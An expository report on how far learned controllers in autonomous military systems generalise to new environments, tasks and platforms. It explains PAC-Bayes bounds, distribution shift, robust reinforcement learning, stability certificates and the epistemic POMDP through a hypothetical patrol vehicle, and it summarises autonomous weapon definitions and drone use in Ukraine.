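# How far learned control generalises in autonomous military systems

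## What a learned controller is, and three ways to reuse it

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into actions, such as moving a missile's fins, setting the speed of a drone's rotors, or steering a ground robot around a ditch. Engineers long wrote military controllers by hand, as explicit rules. Increasingly, they use learned controllers, which are produced by software from recorded examples or practice in simulation. Training can cover only a limited number of conditions, but armed forces use these controllers in places and weather that the training did not include, against people who want them to fail. Generalisation means performing well in conditions that were not among the training examples. Commanders need to know how far a controller generalises before they rely on it, and government lawyers need to know this to judge whether approval for one setting holds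 in another.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

All autonomous machines run the same cycle. Sensors gather data, sensing software interprets it, and control software picks an action. Motors or hydraulic cylinders then drive the wheels, legs, wings or grippers without further human intervention. The sensors register what has changed, and the cycle starts again. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called this cycle "sense-think-act" in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) called it "sense, decide and act" in its 2017 survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which lists the hardware and software behind each step.

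Roboticists usually divide the software in this loop into perception, planning and control. *From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) uses this division to describe TIAMAT, a programme on transferring autonomy from simulation to real machines at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Perception identifies objects and obstacles, planning selects a route or strategy, and control executes it by steering, accelerating or braking. ("Control" is narrower here than "controller", which covers the whole loop.) Each part can fail separately when conditions change. A robot may misread a road sign because the sign's colour or shape varies, or fail to find a way round an unfamiliar barrier. A four-legged robot that runs smoothly in simulation may lose its footing in mud. Errors in one part can also affect another, since a planner that works well with clean data about its surroundings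 may do badly with noisy data from a real camera. A high score for image recognition alone is therefore weak evidence of how the whole vehicle will perform.

### Hand-written and learned controllers

The simplest hand-written controller is an if-then rule. SIPRI's example is a landmine that detonates if the weight on it lies between two set values. The ICRC explained in 2019 that many air-defence systems work in much the same way, firing when an incoming object has a certain trajectory and a speed within a certain range. More complex hand-written controllers use a mathematical model of the world to search for the action that best serves a goal. SIPRI puts the homing function of the Meteor air-to-air missile in this group, because it computes the quickest and most energy-efficient approach to a predetermined target.

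In all of these, an engineer wrote the rules, and another engineer with access to the code can read them. Their weakness is that somebody had to foresee the situation. Any model simplifies the world, so it can always leave out a situation, which programmers call a corner case. Corner cases are very common on land. When SIPRI surveyed the field in 2017, most military ground vehicles could navigate by themselves only in areas that were known in advance and did not change much.

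Machine learning replaces the written rule with a mathematical function that has many adjustable numbers. A training program changes those numbers until the function's outputs are good enough on the training examples. The finished function is called the policy, and it turns what a machine senses into what it does next. It is written π(a | o), the probability of taking action a after observing o, where o may include the recent history of observations and actions as well as the latest camera frame. Developers have to test a policy to find out what it will do in an unfamiliar case, because they cannot look up the answer as they could with an if-then rule. The ICRC noted in 2019 that training stops before use in most civilian applications. The policy in service is then the same one that was tested. Some systems keep learning after deployment, which is one form of adaptation, a change in behaviour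 in response to what the machine encounters. A policy with fixed numbers can also adapt if it has a memory of recent observations.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The developer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens at each step. The software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the total reward over a run, averaged over chance events (many versions give later rewards less weight). Nobody has to demonstrate the right answer, but training optimises the score as written, which may differ from what the developer wanted. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot that learned to flip over and walk on its elbows because its reward favoured walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground.

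Imitation learning starts from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver or an existing program, doing the task. Each recording pairs what the expert observed with what the expert did, and training adjusts the policy until it produces similar actions for similar observations. This requires no reward function and avoids many crashes during training. However, the recordings cover only the situations the expert got into. Good drivers rarely drive into ditches, for example, so their recordings contain little about getting out of one. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025), a survey of work on robots that handle objects, finds "evident overfitting", meaning that policies match their training examples too closely and do worse away from them.

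### A patrol vehicle with a hundred training sites

A hypothetical unarmed patrol vehicle with four wheels, a camera and a laser scanner helps explain the remaining terms. Its developers train it by reinforcement learning in a hundred simulated sites, including depots, airfields and camps, with different fence lines, road surfaces and lighting. The reward function gives points for every stretch of fence the vehicle inspects and deducts points for collisions and wasted time. The developers then freeze the policy, and an army sends the vehicle to a real base. In 2017, SIPRI listed perimeter surveillance as something ground vehicles could already do alone if they had a map. Learning would add the ability to patrol a base without one.

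The platform is the physical machine, here the chassis, motors and sensors. The environment is its surroundings, including terrain, weather, radio signals and other actors, such as guards and stray dogs. The task is what the machine is meant to achieve there. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) formally defines environment and task. An environment consists of the possible states of the world, the observations and actions available to the robot, and a transition function that determines which state follows each action. A task consists of a distribution of starting states, an instruction, and a test that marks a whole run as a success or a failure. Wet grass belongs to the environment because it changes what happens when the vehicle brakes. "Inspect the fence" and "escort the fuel truck" are different tasks even on the same grass, because they have different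 success tests.

Researchers call each variant of the surroundings a context. For the vehicle, one context might be one site on one day, with its own layout, friction and light. The training distribution is the range of contexts, with their frequencies, from which the developers drew the hundred sites. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test, in which the policy trains on a fixed set of contexts and is scored on a second set that shares none of them. The drop in average return between the two sets is the generalisation gap, a measure that *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adopts from supervised learning. If the vehicle inspects 98 per cent of the fence at its training sites and 80 per cent at new ones, the gap is 18 percentage points. The gap has to be read alongside the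 score, because a vehicle that inspects only 40 per cent of the fence at every site has no gap but still performs poorly.

If the program that generated the first hundred sites produces one more, that site is new to the vehicle but comes from the same distribution. An Arctic base does not if the program never generated snow. This difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use is called distribution shift. A change in how often each condition occurs can cause it, even if the vehicle has practised in all of them. If a tenth of the training sites were muddy and the real base is muddy nine days in ten, the vehicle's average performance will fall towards its performance in mud. Moving from any simulated site to a real one is also a shift, and engineers call the resulting difference in performance the sim-to-real gap.

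### New environment, new task, new platform

Saying that a controller "generalises" can mean that it can work in new surroundings, take on a new job, or run a different machine. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

Reuse in a new environment keeps the task and the platform fixed. The patrol vehicle still inspects fences and still has four wheels, but the fence is now in a forest, or ice has replaced the gravel. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies a pure form of this case, in which physical properties such as friction or gravity vary between contexts, the reward function stays the same, and the policy is not retrained before the test. Because success is defined the same way in every environment, developers can compare scores across sites directly, which makes this the easiest kind of reuse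 to measure.

A new task on the same platform changes the definition of success. Suppose the army wants the vehicle to carry ammunition to a guard post, at a base where it already patrols well. Parts of the old skill still help, such as staying on the road and avoiding people. But the reward function didn't include deliveries, and if the policy takes no instruction as input, nobody can request one and the vehicle will keep inspecting the fence. TIAMAT's organisers plan to test the ability to take on new tasks by giving a robot a mission in words, for example to search a disaster scene and report the location of every injured person in a blue shirt. The 2025 imitation-learning survey describes the requirement as recombining earlier skills to perform entirely new tasks, which is harder than coping with a change of lighting.

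Moving the policy to a new platform can fail at a more basic level, because its inputs or outputs may not suit the new machine. The patrol policy outputs a steering angle and a speed. Those commands still make sense for a tracked vehicle, although it turns differently, but a four-legged robot needs commands for every joint. Mounting the camera half a metre higher causes a milder version of the same problem, since every image then differs from the training images. In August 2025, *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* reported good results from several systems on robot bodies absent from their training, but judged that nobody had yet achieved generalisation between robots of different configurations, particularly those with different numbers of independently moving parts.

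The research literature does not always distinguish these kinds of reuse. The same survey lists a change of robot body alongside changes of lighting and background, as a disturbance within a single task. The formal definition of an environment given above includes the robot's observations and actions, so a new camera or a new set of legs counts as a new environment. This is harmless in a proof but can mislead buyers in procurement, because a supplier who has shown that a policy works in many kinds of weather may appear to have shown that it will work on a new vehicle.

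Militaries combine all three kinds of reuse. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, Ukrainian units use one small drone design for many tasks, swapping components to make it an attack drone, a bomber, a reconnaissance aircraft or a radio relay. Ukrainian companies also develop stand-alone software for recognition, navigation and the final approach to a target, which they intend to fit to various platforms. When such software fails on a new aircraft, over new ground and on a new mission, engineers have to vary one of these at a time to find out which change caused the failure.

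### Where armed forces use learning today

In 2017 SIPRI found that machine learning was used in weapon systems only in experimental research. Two years later the ICRC reported that robots working in the real world, such as self-driving cars, commonly used machine learning for computer vision and traditional rules for decisions and control.

The war in Ukraine has made the first of those findings out of date. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Smart weapons*, counts more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision that its forces use to strike targets. Recognition is the most established function. Navigation has followed, and *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025), from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, describes AI-powered visual navigation for areas without satellite positioning. Learning has a narrower role in manoeuvre, mainly in terminal guidance, which steers a drone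 over the last stretch of flight towards a target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that drones with such functions generally still needed an operator to identify the target, and people to retrain the model for new or complex environments. It also found that neither side was using these drones at scale in June 2025.

Sources disagree about how much of an attack any machine now performs alone. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which covers operations in 2026, cites CSIS's view that no deployed system handles everything from identifying a target to striking it. But in 2025 the Institute for the Study of War relayed reports that Russian drones, flying in test groups of two to six, selected targets and needed no operator to authorise the strike. These may have been trials rather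 than regular service, which would partly reconcile the two accounts.

Autonomous systems still use fixed rules. Noorani and colleagues describe current autonomy software in which large learned models interpret images and reinforcement learning handles control, while symbolic logic, a form of explicit rule, can do the planning. Learning is thus used for movement as well as vision, at least in research. Weapons that fire by themselves, such as mines, often need no learning. A ship's close-in gun, for example, can engage an incoming missile based on its speed and direction.

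### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, the system strikes when its sensor readings match a general target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Autonomous navigation alone does not meet the definition, nor does "locking on" to a target that a person has already chosen.

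Governments have been working on similar wording under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. The *Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's December 2025 draft, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the version in the group's later draft report "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting for the treaty's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its final report, with a characterisation of these weapons, by consensus on 4 September 2026.

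Neither definition depends on machine learning. A landmine with a pressure plate is an autonomous weapon system in the ICRC's sense, but a drone that learned to navigate by camera is not if it strikes only targets its pilot has picked. The patrol vehicle doesn't qualify because it carries no weapon. If an army mounted a machine gun on it and left aiming and firing to a remote operator, it still wouldn't qualify, however much of its driving was learned. It would qualify once its software could open fire on anything matching a stored profile, even if the firing rule were a single hand-written line of code. The ICRC warned in 2019 that a software upgrade might be enough to turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

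## What a finite set of training environments can guarantee

The patrol vehicle has practised at a hundred simulated sites, and its developers know how well it did there. Using statistical learning theory, they can turn those results into a guaranteed upper limit on the vehicle's average failure score at new sites, as long as the new sites come from the same distribution as the first hundred. The limit is higher if the new sites come from a different distribution, and the increase depends on how much the two distributions differ.

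### A limit on cost at new sites

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) adapts its guarantee from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples how to label inputs such as photographs. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Majumdar and Max Goldstein presented a first version in 2018.) The paper replaces the photograph with an environment, the label with every state and action in the policy's run there, and the labelling error with the cost of that run. Theorems about labelling errors then apply to robots without a new proof. A whole site, such as a depot, counts as one example, even if the robot spends a thousand hours driving around it.

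The theorem covers a probability distribution over policies. Before seeing any training site, the developers fix a starting distribution P₀, called the prior. After training they settle on a new distribution P, and the robot draws its policy from P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N )

The left side is the true expected cost, averaged over policies drawn from P and over all environments in the distribution D. C_S(P) is the training cost, averaged over the same policies but only over the N training environments, which must be independent draws from D. The cost of each run must be between 0 and 1. The developers choose δ, the accepted risk that the training environments were so unrepresentative that the inequality fails.

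KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution P from the prior P₀. It is the average, under P, of ln(P/P₀). If the prior gives equal weight to L policies and training settles on one of them, the divergence is ln L, so a value of 20 corresponds to picking one policy out of about 485 million. A larger divergence weakens the guarantee because a policy chosen from many candidates is more likely to suit its training sites by luck.

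Suppose the patrol vehicle's cost is the share of the fence it fails to inspect, or 1 if it crashes. Its training cost is 0.05, the divergence is 20 and δ is 0.01. The last column of the table covers a change of distribution, which is explained below.

| Training sites | Added term | Limit on expected cost | Limit after a shift of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
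| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

With a hundred sites, the army can rely only on an average cost below 0.42, although the vehicle's cost in training was 0.05. Using 1,000 sites cuts the added term to roughly a third. A tighter but less readable form of the theorem, which Majumdar and colleagues use for their reported results, lowers the limit for 1,000 sites from 0.17 to about 0.12. The divergence matters as much as the number of sites. If it were 2,000, the added term for 1,000 sites would exceed 1, and the guarantee would be useless because no run can cost more than 1.

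The limit applies to the average cost across environments, so an expected cost of 0.17 is compatible with a vehicle that patrols five of every six sites perfectly and fails completely at the other. The theorem can't be used to predict which sites those failures will occur at. The average is also taken over policies drawn at random from P. If the developers draw one policy and freeze it, as they did with the patrol vehicle, that policy may be worse than the average. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical users may want a single fixed policy and leave that extension to future work. The robot and the cost function stay the same throughout, so the guarantee covers new environments but not a new task, such as delivering ammunition, or a different robot, such as one that walks on four legs.

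### How the guarantees compared with measured results

The authors tested the method on a simulated ground vehicle, a simulated robot arm and a real drone. All the guarantees in the table hold with 99 per cent confidence.

| Experiment | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle, 50 candidate policies | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Ground vehicle, 50 candidate policies | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
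| Ground vehicle, ten adjustable numbers | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Robot arm, neural network | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone, 100 candidate policies | 1,000 | 88.6% | 90% (18 of 20 flights) |

The ground vehicle drove at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. A depth sensor measured distances along 20 rays, and the policy steered the vehicle away from nearby obstacles. A collision within five seconds counted as a failure. Running the policies in 100,000 further environments gave an estimate of the true success rate. Going from 100 to 10,000 training environments raised measured success by less than half a percentage point but raised the guaranteed success rate by eight points, so the extra environments mostly increased certainty about a policy that was already good.

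With only 50 candidates and equal prior weights, the divergence could not exceed ln 50, or about 3.9, so 100 environments were enough for a useful guarantee. In the harder case of the robot arm, a neural network used a depth image of an object to choose where and at what angle to grip it. The gap between guaranteed and measured performance was wider, at 11 points. The network succeeded on 82 per cent of new objects when trained with the divergence penalty and 78 per cent when trained without it, so the penalty seems to have improved the policy as well as certifying it.

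The drone flights are closest to field use, but the theorem does not strictly cover them, because its guarantee applies to new simulated environments and flights with a real airframe in real air come from a different distribution. The researchers trained the policies in simulation, on a model of the drone's movement fitted to measurements, and then flew the 75-gram aircraft around cylinders in a netted area of 7 by 18 metres. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated from those positions what a depth sensor would have measured. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, which is consistent with a success rate of 88.6 per cent, but a drone with a true success rate of 75 per cent would do at least as well about one time in eleven. Armies face the same problem when they count trials for approval.

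### When the new sites come from a different distribution

An army that sends the vehicle abroad breaks the theorem's main premise. The simplest way to measure the damage is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of environments. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share nothing. Let c(E) be the average cost of the policy in environment E, and let D′ be the distribution at the place of use. Then

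C_D′ − C_D = Σ [D′(E) − D(E)] c(E) ≤ Σ max(D′(E) − D(E), 0) = TV(D, D′)

C_D′ ≤ C_D + TV(D, D′) ≤ 0.17 + 0.3 = 0.47

The inequality in the first line holds because c(E) is always between 0 and 1. For the worst possible policy, c(E) is 1 in every environment that has more weight under D′ than under D, and 0 in all others.

A shift of 0.3 could mean that three sites in ten now have snow, which the training program never generated. If the vehicle fails at every snowy site, and snow has displaced the other sites evenly, its expected cost is at most 0.7 × 0.17 + 0.3, or about 0.42. The limit is higher, at 0.47, because it also covers the case where snow has displaced the sites where the vehicle did best. Training on more sites from the old distribution lowers the limit only slightly, to 0.39 with 10,000 sites and 0.35 with unlimited sites.

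In the earlier example, mud goes from a tenth of the conditions in training to nine-tenths in use, so total variation is at least 0.8 and the limit for 1,000 sites rises to 0.97 or more. That is far too pessimistic for a vehicle that has trained in mud. Its developers could instead calculate separate limits for muddy and dry sites and weight them by how often each will occur. The muddy limit would be looser because it would be based on only about a hundred sites, and the weights would require a forecast of how common muddy sites will be.

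Majumdar and colleagues derive a tighter guarantee by assuming that the Kullback–Leibler divergence of D′ from D is at most B. In their test, the training environments favoured small obstacles and the test environments had more large ones, with average radii differing by 11 centimetres. B was 0.0819, which permits a total variation of up to about 0.20. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate on the new distribution was 80.3 per cent and the measured rate was 91.8 per cent. The ordinary guarantee, for a policy trained and used on the old distribution, was 93 per cent. Subtracting 20 points from that for total variation would give a guarantee of 73 per cent, about seven points lower than the one based on Kullback–Leibler divergence.

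The researchers could calculate B because they had written both distributions themselves, but an army has no formula for the distribution of conditions at its next base. The divergence is also infinite if the new distribution includes anything to which the old one gave zero probability, so this version offers no guarantee if, for example, snow is possible at the new base but the training distribution excluded it. Total variation handles that case, but someone still has to estimate the probability of snow.

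### Training for the worst case

Developers can also use training to prepare for a shift. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return across a set of possible environments, rather than the highest average return. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) explain in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that a policy trained in an idealised environment may fail catastrophically if the environment changes slightly.

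Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set the problem out formally. It starts from a nominal environment, usually the simulator, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Around it lies an uncertainty set containing every environment whose probabilities differ from the nominal ones by no more than a radius σ. The learner solves

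max over π of [ min over P in the set of V(π, P) ]

where V(π, P) is the expected return of policy π in environment P. The designer prescribes both the radius and the way of measuring difference. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the radius a "robustness budget". The mathematics finds the best policy for a given set, but it cannot tell the designer whether the set contains the place where the army will go.

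Enlarging the set of environments can reduce performance in ordinary conditions. Suppose the patrol vehicle has a fast setting that inspects 98 per cent of the fence on dry ground and 40 per cent on ice, and a slow setting that inspects 80 per cent on both. The robust choice is the setting with the best worst case. If the set contains only dry ground, that is the fast setting. If it also contains ice, the worst case is 40 per cent for fast and 80 per cent for slow, so the robust choice is slow. The vehicle then inspects 18 percentage points less of the fence on every dry day, even if ice comes one day in a hundred, because the choice doesn't depend on how often ice occurs. In general, enlarging the set can never raise the best worst-case return, and a robust policy can never beat the ordinary optimum in the nominal environment. The theory doesn't give a typical size for the loss, which depends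 on the machine and the set.

The usual sets can also be harsher than any real place. To keep the calculation manageable, researchers let the worst case vary independently for each combination of state and action. The ground may then be slippery whenever the vehicle brakes and firm whenever sliding would help. A policy built for such ground is also safe on real mud, but may be slower than necessary.

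Training a robust policy can take far more or far less data than ordinary training, depending on the measure of difference between environments. For S states, A actions and a permitted shortfall ε from the best return, ordinary learning from a simulator needs on the order of SA/[(1−γ)³ε²] samples, where γ is the discount applied to each further step into the future. Chen and colleagues report that robust learning with total variation needs on the order of SA/[(1−γ)² max(1−γ, σ) ε²], where σ is the radius. For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.3, that is about thirty times fewer samples than ordinary learning. With the chi-square divergence, a radius of 1 and the same γ, robust learning needs about a hundred times more samples than ordinary learning. Needing fewer samples means that the learner gets close to the best worst-case policy sooner, but it doesn't make that policy better or less cautious.

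*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves that when uncertainty sets are defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence, rare transitions can make learning inherently slow, even at a fixed level of uncertainty. For example, if a vehicle rolls over once in 100,000 simulated turns, a worst case that makes rollovers more common depends heavily on that small probability, which takes many turns to estimate.

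Within each of these sets, only what happens after an action varies. The states, actions and reward stay the same. In the terms used for the patrol vehicle, robust training addresses new environments but not new tasks or platforms.

### Stability certificates

An older kind of guarantee from control engineering covers every run instead of the average. It applies to tasks such as hovering, where the machine should return to a target state after a disturbance. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If the controller makes V fall at every step, the machine must approach the target.

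Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, use a version that also fixes the speed. Let x_t be the deviation from the target at step t. The conditions are

α₁‖x_t‖² ≤ V(x_t) ≤ α₂‖x_t‖² and V(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − α₃) V(x_t)

Applying the second condition t times and then using the first gives

‖x_t‖ ≤ √(α₂/α₁) · (1 − α₃)^(t/2) · ‖x₀‖

The paper sets α₁ = 1, α₂ = 2 and α₃ = 0.15. A drone that starts a metre from its hover point is then within about 2.4 centimetres of it after 50 steps, for any starting state the conditions cover. The calculation uses no assumption about how often each gust or starting position occurs.

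The proof requires V to fall at every state the machine might visit, under the physics it will actually meet. An engineer can sometimes prove this for a simple machine with known equations. Zhang and colleagues study machines whose equations are unknown, so they train one neural network as the policy and another as V, using recorded sequences of steps. They state that a learned V lacks the strict mathematical guarantee of an analytical one. Training can penalise any failure of V to fall at the recorded states, but V may still fail to fall at states between them.

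Their simulated results were still good. A quadrotor trained to follow horizontal spirals also followed vertical spirals and looping curves, with a position error of about 0.02, and a car trained on straight lines followed circles and waves. Performance fell under extreme disturbances or far from the training distribution, and they propose retraining the policy for the new conditions.

Even a fully proved certificate leaves much of a military task uncovered. It shows that a drone will return to its planned path, but not that the path is free of cables or leads to the right place. The version in *MSACL* also assumes that the controller observes the full state exactly, but a drone with a faulty position estimate can settle stably in the wrong spot. Extra payload, a damaged rotor or thinner air changes the drone's dynamics, so the engineer must check the certificate's conditions again.

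### Limits set by the sensors

Some failures would remain even after unlimited training, because the sensors do not supply enough information for the task. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) gives an upper bound on the expected reward of any policy that uses a given sensor, regardless of the policy's design, training data or computing power.

The ceiling depends on the best reward a robot could earn by choosing its action before seeing the sensor reading (the blind reward) and on how much information the reading carries about the true state. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the ceiling is the largest p for which the divergence between a coin with success rate p and a coin whose success rate equals the blind reward does not exceed that information.

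Suppose the patrol vehicle reaches a fork where one road is blocked, with either road equally likely. Without a sensor, it succeeds half the time. If a sensor identifies the blocked road correctly 80 per cent of the time, its reading carries about 0.19 units of information, and the formula gives a ceiling on the success rate of exactly 0.8, which no amount of training can raise. If the left road were always open, the vehicle could succeed every time without the sensor. The ceiling therefore depends on both the sensor and the task, so a camera that is good enough for following a fence may be too poor for reading a number plate.

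In the paper's most realistic test, a robot chose one of ten manoeuvres to pass six randomly placed cylinders. With a depth sensor that measured along five rays, no controller could have more than a 0.79 chance of avoiding a collision, at 95 per cent confidence. A neural network using 50 rays exceeded that limit, reaching about 0.86. Sensor range had a similar effect, since a network with a 1.5-metre sensor beat the limit for a 0.9-metre one. Such a calculation could show a buyer, before any flight test, that software moved to a cheaper aircraft with a weaker sensor cannot match its old performance.

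It could not show that the new aircraft will reach its ceiling, because the proof only rules out doing better. The calculation also requires a known sensor model, a way to sample the situations the robot will face, and a finite list of actions. Majumdar and colleagues leave inaccurate sensor models to future work, so a ceiling worked out for clear air says little about smoke. Nor does the result concern training on too few environments, since the ceiling would apply even to a designer who knew the distribution perfectly. (A policy that cannot tell which environment it is in faces a related difficulty, which researchers formalise as the epistemic POMDP.)

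### When similar environments are still hard to learn

Developers often hope that a policy will carry over to a new environment that closely resembles the old one. The simulation lemma, an established result, supports this if the resemblance is very close. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, state it for runs of H steps whose total reward is at most 1. If two environments' rewards differ by at most ξ_r at each step and their transition probabilities by at most ξ_tr in total variation, then any policy's expected return differs between them by at most H(ξ_r + ξ_tr). For a patrol of 1,000 decisions with identical rewards, a difference of 0.0001 in transition probabilities at each step changes the expected return by at most 0.1. If the difference is 0.001, the limit rises to 1, which is the whole available range.

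Malik and colleagues then prove that nothing comparable holds in general once the differences are around 1/H. They construct a family of environments that share the same states, actions and physics, with only slightly different rewards. A learner can solve any one of them efficiently, and a single policy is optimal in all of them from the common starting point. Even so, any algorithm needs on the order of min(A^H, 2^d) queries to find, with probability at least one half, a policy whose average return is within a quarter of the best simple (linear) policy's. Here A is the number of actions, d is the number of features describing each state and action, and each query simulates the result of one action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, that is around 10¹⁵ queries.

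The construction is a tree with one path for every sequence of actions. The small differences in reward are just enough to hide the shared policy on one path, so the learner must search nearly every path. Being able to jump to any state and freely sample new environments does not help the learner. A second version, which keeps the rewards fixed and varies the physics slightly, is equally hard.

This theorem is a worst-case result about finding a policy. It refutes one argument a supplier might make, that training must generalise because the environments are similar, each is easy to solve and one policy works in all of them. It does not show that generalisation is impossible, since these families are designed so that such a policy exists, and it gives no reason to think that military bases resemble the tree.

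Learning becomes tractable under the stronger condition that one policy is nearly optimal in every environment from every state, not just the starting state. For the patrol vehicle, a single policy would have to do nearly as well as possible at every base, even after the vehicle takes a wrong turn or is pushed off the road. The proof covers only environments that share the same physics and have no element of chance, which the authors call a toy setting. Even there, for 100 steps, ten actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and 99 per cent confidence, the theorem prescribes about 12 million environments at each step.

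## Why a policy can fail when it cannot tell which environment it is in

The PAC-Bayes bound limits a policy's average cost at new sites, but it doesn't help developers decide what the policy should do there after a first mistake. Standard training often produces a policy that keeps making the same mistake. Ghosh (2021), in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, traces this to uncertainty that remains after training. A limited set of training environments is consistent with several accounts of how the world works, and the policy gets no signal showing which one is true. The article summarises research by Ghosh, Jad Rahme, Sergey Levine and three others.

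### Two routes to the far fence

At a new base, the patrol vehicle has to reach a distant stretch of fence. Two tracks, A and B, lead there, and exactly one is open. A dark patch lies across track A. Similar patches at the training sites were wet tarmac, but the training data also fit a rule that patches of this shape are deep water. In this example, the probability that A is open, given those data, is 80 per cent.

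A policy trained in the usual way takes A, the action with the higher estimated return. If the track is flooded, the vehicle backs out and returns to the fork. The camera image there is the same as before, so a policy that uses only the current image picks A again. A policy that remembers the failed attempt can try B instead, and needs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 attempts on average.

A policy without memory does better by choosing at random than by always choosing A. If it takes A with probability p on each visit to the fork, the average number of attempts is 0.8/p + 0.2/(1 − p), which is lowest when p is two-thirds.

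| Policy at the fork | Gets through | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 80% of the time | No finite average |
| A or B with equal probability | Always, eventually | 2.0 |
| A with probability two-thirds | Always, eventually | 1.8 |
| A, then B if A fails | Always | 1.2 |

### How a fully observed problem becomes a partially observed one

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the policy sees the full current state, and the next state depends only on that state and the chosen action. Every such problem has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory, because the current state contains everything relevant. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), part of the state is hidden. The best policy then generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to choose some actions at random.

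Ghosh's argument turns the first kind of problem into the second. Let D be the evidence from training, and let M be a candidate environment, meaning a complete account of what each action leads to at every site, including new ones. Many candidates agree on the training sites and differ elsewhere. Starting from a prior probability for each candidate, Bayes' rule gives P(M | D), its probability after training. The epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge) is then a game with the following rules. At the start of each run, chance draws one M from P(M | D) and keeps it fixed until the run ends. The full state is the pair (M, s_t), but the policy observes only s_t, the situation within that environment. Its expected return is

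J(π) = Σ P(M | D) J_M(π), summed over all candidates M

where J_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in environment M. The right-hand side is also the return to expect at a new site, given everything that training revealed. A policy therefore generalises as well as possible if and only if it is optimal in the epistemic POMDP. At the fork there are two candidates, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

The result requires a sound prior. If the developers assigned flooding zero probability, the calculation would never favour route B. The guarantees based on Kullback–Leibler divergence have the same weakness, as the snow example showed.

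The difficulty disappears if one policy is optimal in every candidate environment, because it then doesn't matter which one is M. But Ghosh's team proved that a policy can be optimal in many candidates, though not all, and still generalise poorly. They also proved that the best policy may take actions that are not the best in any candidate. For example, the vehicle could climb a bank to look at both tracks. That would waste time if either A or B were known to be open, but it may be the best first move when neither is. Training that treats each site as fully known would discourage this detour.

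More training data can reduce this kind of uncertainty. Whether patches of a certain shape are water, for example, is a fixed fact that data from more training sites might reveal. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) contrasts this with meta-reinforcement learning, where the environment is a distribution over tasks and the uncertainty is inherent. The weight of the vehicle's load, for instance, may vary from one patrol to the next, however much the developers know.

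### The image-guessing experiment

Ghosh's team isolated the effect in a game built from a standard collection of clothing images. The policy sees a picture and names the item. A correct answer ends the run without a penalty, while a wrong one loses a point and brings back the same picture. When shown a new picture, a policy trained with deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, either named the item correctly on the first turn or repeated the same wrong label on every turn.

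The researchers compared the original policy with two altered versions. One guessed at random after a first error, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least probable. All three performed equally well in training, but both altered versions did better on new pictures. A developer looking only at training scores would have had no reason to choose either altered version.

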